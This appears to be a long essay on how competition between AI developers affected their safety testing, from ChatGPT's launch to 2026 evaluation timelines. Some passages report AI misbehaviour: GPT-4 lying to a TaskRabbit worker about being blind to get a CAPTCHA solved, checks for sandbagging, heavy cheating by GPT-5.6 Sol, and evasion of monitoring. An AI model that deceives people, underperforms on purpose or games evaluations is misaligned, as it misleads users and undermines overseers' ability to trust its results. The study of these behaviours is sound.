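Evidence from contests with larger stakes suggests that people take more risks when they are behind, but not when they are far behind. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and at world and European championships. Lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it, and heavier weights are riskier. Those in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than those in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking and disappeared below 17th place.

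A likely reason is that lifters far down the ranking have little chance of catching up. Similarly, in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a mathematical model of a contest, the follower makes risky moves while it can still catch up and drops out once the lead is large. The leader may also gamble when the follower is close to giving up, to force it out. The regression on the AI race couldn't have detected a pattern like the weightlifters' because it assumes that every extra step has the same effect.

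Leaders sometimes take risks too. In *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, Nishihata and Otani (2024) found that bench-press competitors attempted heavier weights under pressure from rivals ranked below them as well as above. An AI developer faces both kinds of pressure if it is chasing one competitor while another is close behind.

A leader has more reason to copy a follower's gamble if the two gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If they always have the same result, a leader who copies the follower stays ahead whatever happens. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, tested this in a two-person experiment and found that risk-taking depended on both the size of the lead and how closely the outcomes were linked, mostly as theory predicted. The outcomes for two AI developers may be linked in this way if they take the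 same shortcut in training.

The size of the prize also matters. In the AI race experiment, the winner received 100 units, while a player could earn at most about 22 from nine rounds of play. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) found that people take more risks when a smaller share of contestants wins. If several AI companies can be highly profitable at once, their managers have less reason to take risks than the players in the AI race experiment had.

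Experiments on patent races measure how hard people compete, not how much risk they take. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players made the most effort when they were tied, less when they led and least when they followed. That experiment varied who started ahead, so some leaders didn't have to earn their lead. Its results suggest that even a small lead can relieve some of the pressure to compete.

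The experiment most like safety testing is about checking evidence before acting. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) asked 400 students to guess whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. Before each guess, a student could turn over between five and 15 cards. Turning over five gave a 71% chance of being right, and turning over all 15 gave certainty. But each student could turn over only 100 cards in a block of guesses, so more checking meant fewer guesses. Some students earned a fixed rate per point, while others earned a higher or lower rate if they came first or last in a group of five.

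Competition reduced checking only when students could see their rivals' performance or how much their rivals were checking. Competing students with this information made about one more guess per block than students on the fixed rate, out of roughly 13 (p = 0.011). Those without it made about one fewer, though this difference is less certain (p = 0.092). This fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that a race can be more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The students weren't necessarily reckless, because turning over only five cards gave the best average score.

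In the experiment by Brookins and colleagues, competing students further behind the top score tended to check less, but the evidence is noisy (p = 0.118). Students who learned they were in first place checked about as much as before.

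## ChatGPT and the end of Google's lead, 2022–2023

In the summer of 2022, at least three companies had advanced chatbots that the public couldn't freely use. Google had led the field for years. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. The company announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and later built another, LaMDA. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in early 2021, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. By August, OpenAI was testing early versions of GPT-4.

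Outsiders had no way to compare these models. GPT-4 was probably the strongest, so Google may have lost its technical lead without knowing it, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT ran on a model older than GPT-4. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said ChatGPT's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Google lost its lead with the public to ChatGPT, which is different from losing a technical lead.

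### Why Google held back

Three people told the New York Times that Google had judged Meena too risky to release. The report appears in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In August 2022 Google let consumers try a limited version of LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of that year, according to Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who had come to believe it was sentient.

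In December, after ChatGPT's release, senior managers explained the delay to staff and in public. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told employees that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for it, CNBC reported. James Manyika, a senior vice president, spoke of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

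Current and former employees gave the Post more commercial reasons. A single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Google might also be liable if its own answer was harmful or plagiarised, and managers feared headlines about a biased model. They had seen Microsoft withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users got it to produce racist abuse, and Meta withdraw its science model Galactica after three days in November 2022.

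### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives an early account of why the company held Claude back. Anthropic used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only when the best public models had nearly caught up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that the company had delayed Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. He later called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that the delay probably cost billions of dollars. Amodei told him the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

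On this account, Anthropic believed it was ahead, but waited for safety reasons and let others pass it. But Anthropic gave this account afterwards, and it hasn't published a schedule of the tests it ran in those months. It may also have had practical reasons to wait. It had about 50 staff, and a public chatbot is expensive to run. ChatGPT's computing probably cost OpenAI millions of dollars a week.

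### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

The evidence about GPT-4 is better because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes what the testers did. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. The experts tried to make early versions of the model misbehave. OpenAI added safeguards in response, and testing continued on the new versions.

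Some testers compared GPT-4 with search engines on the same weapons-related questions. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research with no loss of accuracy, but many of its answers were too vague to use. Another tester connected the model to tools for searching the chemistry literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found similar chemicals for sale, and the tester had one delivered to their home. Cybersecurity experts found that the model could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks.

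The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources. In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested couldn't replicate on their own. But it couldn't train the model further for the task, and it never tested the final version, which could process more text at once and was better at solving problems. ARC's main problem was limited access to the model, which extra months alone wouldn't have fixed.

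The testing changed GPT-4. The early version suggested ways to kill many people with one dollar, while the released version refused. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's previous model on an internal test of avoiding false statements. OpenAI had trained it to avoid such statements partly on data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, so releasing a weaker model early helped make a stronger one more reliable.

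OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before releasing GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In 2026, some outside testers get only days to test a model. But OpenAI also used those six months to prepare the product, and it was still running internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March.

OpenAI said it waited six months to launch GPT-4 partly because it feared a race that would lower safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would both slow the race, but OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months.

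### Why ChatGPT came first

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some executives worried that a rival would release one before GPT-4 was ready, and they also wanted feedback from users, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in Picciano's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, identifies the rival as Anthropic. Four people said that rumours of its chatbot had prompted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give the order. OpenAI had previously considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

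Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree about the two weeks and the fear of a rival. If Reuters' sources are right, the model that Anthropic held back to avoid a race helped start one. OpenAI was probably ahead but hurried because it feared progress it couldn't see, as the United States did in the missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.

OpenAI rushed out only the weaker model, though, and kept testing GPT-4 for three and a half more months. This resembles an option in the race model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a state can deploy an older version that it understands better. According to both reports, OpenAI had originally planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, so ChatGPT's success doesn't seem to have shortened testing by much.

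### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Some of the public used GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished preparing it for release. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot. In March, according to Neuron Makers, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had run on GPT-4 all along.

Microsoft's chatbot soon likened an Associated Press journalist to Hitler and urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's months of testing hadn't prevented this behavior in the version Microsoft released.

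Ten months before Google released a rival chatbot, Microsoft employees warned in writing that their company's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Chief executive Satya Nadella still decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready. In October Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest AI ethics teams to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest. The company's responsible AI chief said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

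Nadella's decision and the October changes came before ChatGPT existed, so it can't explain them. Microsoft may have gambled because it was far behind Google in search and had more to gain than to lose. Competition was certainly shaping its managers' thinking by March, when the executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that the gap between the first company and the rest is sometimes "measured in weeks". He called it a "fatal error" to worry about problems that Microsoft could fix later.

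### Google's response

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red" in December 2022 and asked the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help with its AI plans. The executives who review new technology met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, according to an internal slide presentation described in a New York Times article reprinted in Deccan Herald. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for a chatbot in search, but for other products the company would accept a lower standard and try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output instead of preventing it.

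The same presentation described a "Green Lane" for faster ethics reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept, according to another reprint, in Khaleej Times. These slides are stronger evidence than employees' memories because they record what managers planned at the time. The evidence for other changes varies:

| Reported change at Google | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Faster ethics reviews and more tolerance of risk | Slides seen by the New York Times |
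| An instruction to speed up AI projects | A recording of a manager describing the meeting, reviewed by the New York Times |
| A lower pass mark for fairness | A manager's remarks at a December meeting, quoted by Bloomberg |
| An instruction to safety staff not to get in the way | Unnamed current and former employees |
| Removal of advice to block the chatbot's release | Two unnamed people, whose account the manager disputes |

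The manager was Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group. In the recording, she describes Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, telling the review council that releasing AI was the company's priority and asking members to "get in line". At the December meeting, she suggested a product might launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85% instead of 99%, while child safety still had to reach 100%, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of Bloomberg's investigation.

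According to Fortune (2023), Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 as an experimental service built on LaMDA. Google had given staff 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, Quartz reported. One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar" in messages that Bloomberg saw. An employee wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal note asking the company not to launch Bard.

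In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release, but she removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to the New York Times' sources. Gennai says she corrected mistakes and added risks. She also says the reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to launch, because Bard was an experiment. Senior leaders in product, research and business then approved a limited release with guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch.

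Even if Gennai's account is right and she changed nothing improperly, the people who assessed the risks had no power to stop the launch. Still, Fortune's reviewer found Bard tamer than Bing, and some Google employees believed it was safer than its competitors.

### Did competition remove Google's caution?

One reading is that Google's lead allowed it to be careful until a rival took it away. The timing supports this, since Google kept its chatbots restricted for more than two years while no rival had a popular one, then loosened its reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's success. Another reading is that Google was protecting its advertising income and reputation, and changed course when waiting became a greater threat to its business than releasing a chatbot.

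Several facts support the commercial explanation. Google's slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks of the technology. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for certain sensitive topics and cloud deals. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2020, told the Post that people who warned of harm had never had much power. In her view, Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

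Meta was cautious even though it was not the clear leader. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said its Blenderbot chatbot was boring "because it was made safe", and its staff had to answer questions about how the public might misinterpret their work. OpenAI, which probably had the best model, released a chatbot in two weeks. Among these companies, caution seems to have depended more on how much reputation they had to lose than on their technical position. Anthropic is the exception, because it was careful despite being small and little known.

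Google's delay also doesn't seem to have produced a chatbot that its reviewers considered ready. Bureaucracy caused some of the delay. One former employee said that before the code red, engineers could hardly get access to the company's most advanced models, which probably made the models' faults harder to find. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw some of the changes after ChatGPT's release as improvements.

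Google probably wanted to wait to protect its reputation, and it could do so because it was ahead. A company that withholds an unreliable chatbot to avoid embarrassment still protects the public from it. But this kind of caution lasts only while the company loses little by waiting, and it doesn't do much about dangers that are unlikely to make the news.

Google also reacted to ChatGPT, a product it could see, while it knew little about GPT-4. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment likewise responded more clearly to a rival's last move than to their own position. A technical leader may therefore stop being careful when a rival releases a popular product, even if the rival's technology is no better.

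### Joining the race for the sake of safety

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the month it published its case for building frontier models at all. It gave four reasons why safety researchers need them:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.
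- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models are dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Amodei adds that a careful company can influence its competitors. He points out that other developers adopted safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. He compares the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by taking risks but all would do better if they were all careful. He says he wants to change those incentives.

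Anthropic's four reasons support working with large models, but not necessarily having the best one. A company three months behind could do nearly all of this research. It would need a lead only if it also wanted to be able to delay without being overtaken. Yet Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

The main objection is that an extra competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams mean a smaller average gap between the top two, so a company that joins the race to gain time for safety leaves less time for the others. In *Anthropic*, a note on the company's essay, Matuschak complains that the essay doesn't discuss how Anthropic's work will affect other developers. He also expects the company's founders, funders and employees to face enormous pressure to speed up.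 Anthropic admits that safety research could accelerate dangerous technology and calls the choice a balancing act, but doesn't estimate how large the effect might be.

If rumours about Claude led OpenAI to release its chatbot in November 2022 instead of March 2023, Anthropic's entry started the race about three and a half months early, even though Anthropic had released nothing. The effect may have been smaller, because OpenAI was already building an assistant, GPT-4 was nearly finished, and Google or another rival might have caused the same alarm. A race would probably have started by the spring of 2023 anyway.

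Losing three and a half months to the rush to launch ChatGPT could be reasonable if Anthropic's research made later models much safer and nobody else would have done that research. The loss is harder to justify if it recurs with every new model. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluator Arena, told Reuters in 2026 that people now expect each Anthropic release to bring one from OpenAI soon after, and vice versa. If each release brings the next one forward by even two weeks, seven releases would lose as much time as the rush to launch ChatGPT did.

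## Testing time as rivals closed in, 2024–2026

When OpenAI spent six months testing and revising GPT-4, no competitor had released a model as good. Two years later, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all had models close to OpenAI's best, and outside testers often got about a week. The dates only loosely support a link between OpenAI losing its lead and losing testing time, because some testing periods were already short by September 2024 and then got longer as rivals caught up.

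### How long outside testers had

Developers publish little about how long their own staff test a model, so the best record covers outside testers. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and evaluators have made public. An AI model did the research, and miclchen checked and corrected parts of it. The main entries are:

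| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Individual experts | About ten weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
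| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

GPT-4o's ten weeks aren't really comparable with the rest. During that time, a group of experts tried successive versions while OpenAI was still training the model. METR and the UK institute mostly run prepared tests on a nearly finished model, which takes less time. Ten weeks of access also doesn't show that OpenAI waited for the results. Windows Central reported that OpenAI planned GPT-4o's launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and one person involved said, "We basically failed at the process."

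Following the same tester over time gives a fairer comparison. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks in November. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days between two releases ten weeks apart. These series are short and have large gaps. Google hardly appears in the record, apart from "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024.

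The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Testing of GPT-5 came closest to this. METR got a first version four weeks before the release and shared preliminary results after about three weeks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise found that outside access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers about their most recent tests for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies. Two developers reported the longest access they gave any outside tester, and both chose "more than two weeks", although "more than three" was also an option. The survey asked only about the tester with the most time, so the testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks may still be right.

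### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

In April 2025, eight people who had tested OpenAI's models, as staff or outsiders, told the Financial Times that they now got "just days" for work that used to take months (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*, 2025). Some had less than a week, and one called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

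Critics objected to the quality of the tests as well as the time allowed for them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could make its models more dangerous by training them further, for example on biology data, but had done this only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini gives such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model. Testers also worked on earlier versions of models rather than the versions OpenAI released, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

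Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, that no standard required the extra training, and that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the ones it released.

METR's report on o3, published a few days later, supports parts of both accounts. METR had at least 15 days with the model, twice as long as with GPT-4.5, so not every tester had only a few days. But METR called this "a relatively short time" and expected more effort to bring out higher performance, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced the start of safety testing for o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before the release. OpenAI may have tested some version of o3 for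 months while outsiders had days or weeks with a late version.

According to TechBriefly, one person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only two months into the work. A one-week test would presumably have missed them. But this is one anonymous person's memory, and testers in 2022 had fewer ready-made tests, so testers today would probably find the same abilities faster.

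Apollo Research's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and Anthropic released the model without one on 5 February.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the general trade-off in giving testers more time. In a short period, testers can use simple prompts and attacks to find obvious weaknesses. With longer access they can design, adapt and debug better tests, but the developer has to supervise the testers for longer and may have to delay the release.

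### Reasons other than competition

OpenAI's explanation for shorter tests, automation, has some support. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, and people would have needed far longer to read all that text. But automation only justifies a shorter test if the results are as good, and it wouldn't have helped Apollo much, because nobody had designed the experiments yet.

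Another explanation is that developers now release smaller updates more often, and a small update needs less testing. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes. It also projected that OpenAI's models would, at worst, reach a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. It considered that too low for the two dangers it was studying: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that survives on its own outside human control. After such a forecast, testers mainly need to check that the next model is still on the trend.

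This fits the extra week METR had with GPT-5, but not the six days it had with o1-preview. That was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Frequent releases also make long tests hard to schedule. GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1. Since 20 working days of testing take four weeks, a company releasing models at that pace would have to start testing each one before it had released the last. Competition is one reason releases are so frequent. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases, according to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). Steven Adler, the researcher who quit, argued that even if one developer acts responsibly, rivals can "cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to go faster.

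Expensive benchmarks are a weaker explanation for the short testing periods, because they limit what testers can do in a week but don't explain why a developer would give them a week and not a month. Lawrence Chan told Axios that the short periods and limited access both arise because companies let testers in voluntarily. Testers have to keep a company's goodwill, so they can't insist on more time. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, all three developers that answered a question about usage said they capped how much outside testers could use the model.

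More testing time wouldn't solve every problem. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a version of the model without safeguards. The model cheated so often that METR couldn't measure its time horizon. The estimate was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Another month with the same tasks wouldn't have settled which estimate to use. METR added that checking whether a model had learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

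Competition has probably shortened some tests, mostly by making releases more frequent. It is hard to say by how much because developers publish few of their testing dates.

### OpenAI's code red in December 2025

Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was the first model to score above 1,500 on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, according to Invezz (2025). On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Invezz lists shopping and health agents and a personal assistant called Pulse among the delayed projects. The ChatGPT teams were to hold daily calls, and staff could switch projects temporarily to help.

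These were commercial projects, and delaying agents that act on a user's behalf may have spared OpenAI's safety staff some work. The effect on GPT-5.2 matters more. OpenAI released the model on 11 December but had planned to release it later that month, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. If so, the code red brought the release forward by less than three weeks.

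Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it existed before Altman's memo. Simo also said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident staff have followed its safety protocols.

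There is little independent evidence either way. Some OpenAI employees reportedly asked for GPT-5.2 to be released later so that they could improve it, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, but improving a model isn't the same as testing its safety. Customers who tried the model, such as Shopify and Zoom, were helping to test its performance.

METR published no report on GPT-5.2, but that is weak evidence about how the code red affected testing. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no METR reports between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so GPT-5.5 went without one too. METR had also concluded, only three weeks before GPT-5.2's release, that further small improvements would probably pose little risk of the kinds it studied.

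Competition probably brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cancelled a safety test to release it sooner, though it may have shortened one. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the dates when its internal and outside testers got the model.

The episode also shows that a company can feel behind when it may be ahead. Altman had told staff that OpenAI's next reasoning model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Briefly, but this didn't lead OpenAI to take longer over the release. Gemini 3 also did less damage than Altman had feared, and OpenAI expected to end the code red in January (Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*). In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before.

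### Do the leaders test and publish more?

In the summer of 2026 they did, on the whole. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Two of the six areas they graded bear directly on testing. Risk assessment covers internal and outside tests, and information sharing covers what a company publishes and reports:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
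|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

The three companies with the strongest models also ranked highest for safety. OpenAI came first on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers. The Chinese companies had not published a safety framework, the document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

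xAI did badly even though it had more money than most followers. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no test results on whether its models could do AI research. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, until August.

Leading developers have also been late with safety testing and reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models available, in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its own teams were using its model before outsiders finished testing it. Google said it had slightly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and hadn't mentioned this in the model card, whereas Z.ai and Meta said they had released the same version they tested. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 safety experts claimed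 OpenAI had left out safeguards against misbehaviour that its own rules required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed that the rules required them.

The grades also depend on what companies disclose. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would look much like one that doesn't test. Five companies returned the institute's survey, and returning it is one of the 37 indicators. The four that didn't return it include all three companies with an overall F. Some of the gap between leaders and followers therefore reflects openness, which also matters, rather than testing.

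Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable and says that frontier developers are disclosing less. Its chapter on *Responsible AI* (2026) found that transparency about models fell in 2025 after rising in 2024. The fall is consistent with close competition making companies more secretive, but a single year's change could have many causes.

### Why the correlation doesn't settle the question

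A lead might give a company time to test, but something else might produce both the lead and the testing. Money is the obvious candidate, since a company that can afford the largest training runs can also afford safety researchers and outside testers. Anthropic's founders wanted to do safety research before they had a leading model, so the company's high grade may have more to do with who founded it than with its position.

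Leaders also have more to test for, because the strongest model is usually the first to reach a dangerous ability. A follower may assume that the leader's tests have already shown what a model of that strength can do. That would be a poor reason to skip testing its own safeguards, but it would still produce a gap in the grades. Governments also pay more attention to the strongest models. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

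Testing could even help a company get ahead, because researchers who can measure a model's abilities and catch it cheating can see which changes to its training worked.

If a lead were the main cause of a company's grade, the grade should change when the company's position does. In the index's previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a C+ and Google had a C, although Google had just released a model that beat OpenAI's best on several measures. Anthropic ranked first for safety both then and in July. But grades may respond slowly, since a company can take the lead in a day and needs months to build a testing team.

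Comparing leaders with followers also doesn't show whether a company tests for longer when its own lead is larger. The closest evidence is METR's record with OpenAI, in which testing time rose as the lead shrank. METR had six days with o1-preview, when no rival had released a reasoning model, and three weeks with GPT-5, when several had. This doesn't show that losing a lead makes a company more careful, because METR's methods had become more ambitious and GPT-5 was more capable, so there was more to test.

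The latest changes have also been similar at the leader and its closest rival. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic has since gone further in one respect, committing to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for its own AI research, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). This should shorten Anthropic's lead by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model.

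## Company safety rules that depend on a rival's position

Some developers have written down how their safety rules will change if a rival gets ahead, catches up or cuts corners. Anthropic has gone furthest, explicitly promising to delay for safety while it has a significant lead.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other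 project would succeed within two years.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a promise like OpenAI's reduces the danger by removing a team from the race. But the promise suits a race in which the leader is years ahead. When two companies are two or three months apart and one will probably build AGI within two years, the other probably will too. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values.

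In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

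The minimum for OpenAI's safeguards is therefore the rival's safeguards plus a margin. The clause also doesn't depend on who is ahead. OpenAI could use it even with a six-month lead if the rival's weaker model was dangerous enough.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what other developers did. This condition was looser than OpenAI's clause because it didn't require a rival to have released anything.

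### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023–2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for preventing catastrophes. The first version, from September 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Under it, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set of safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

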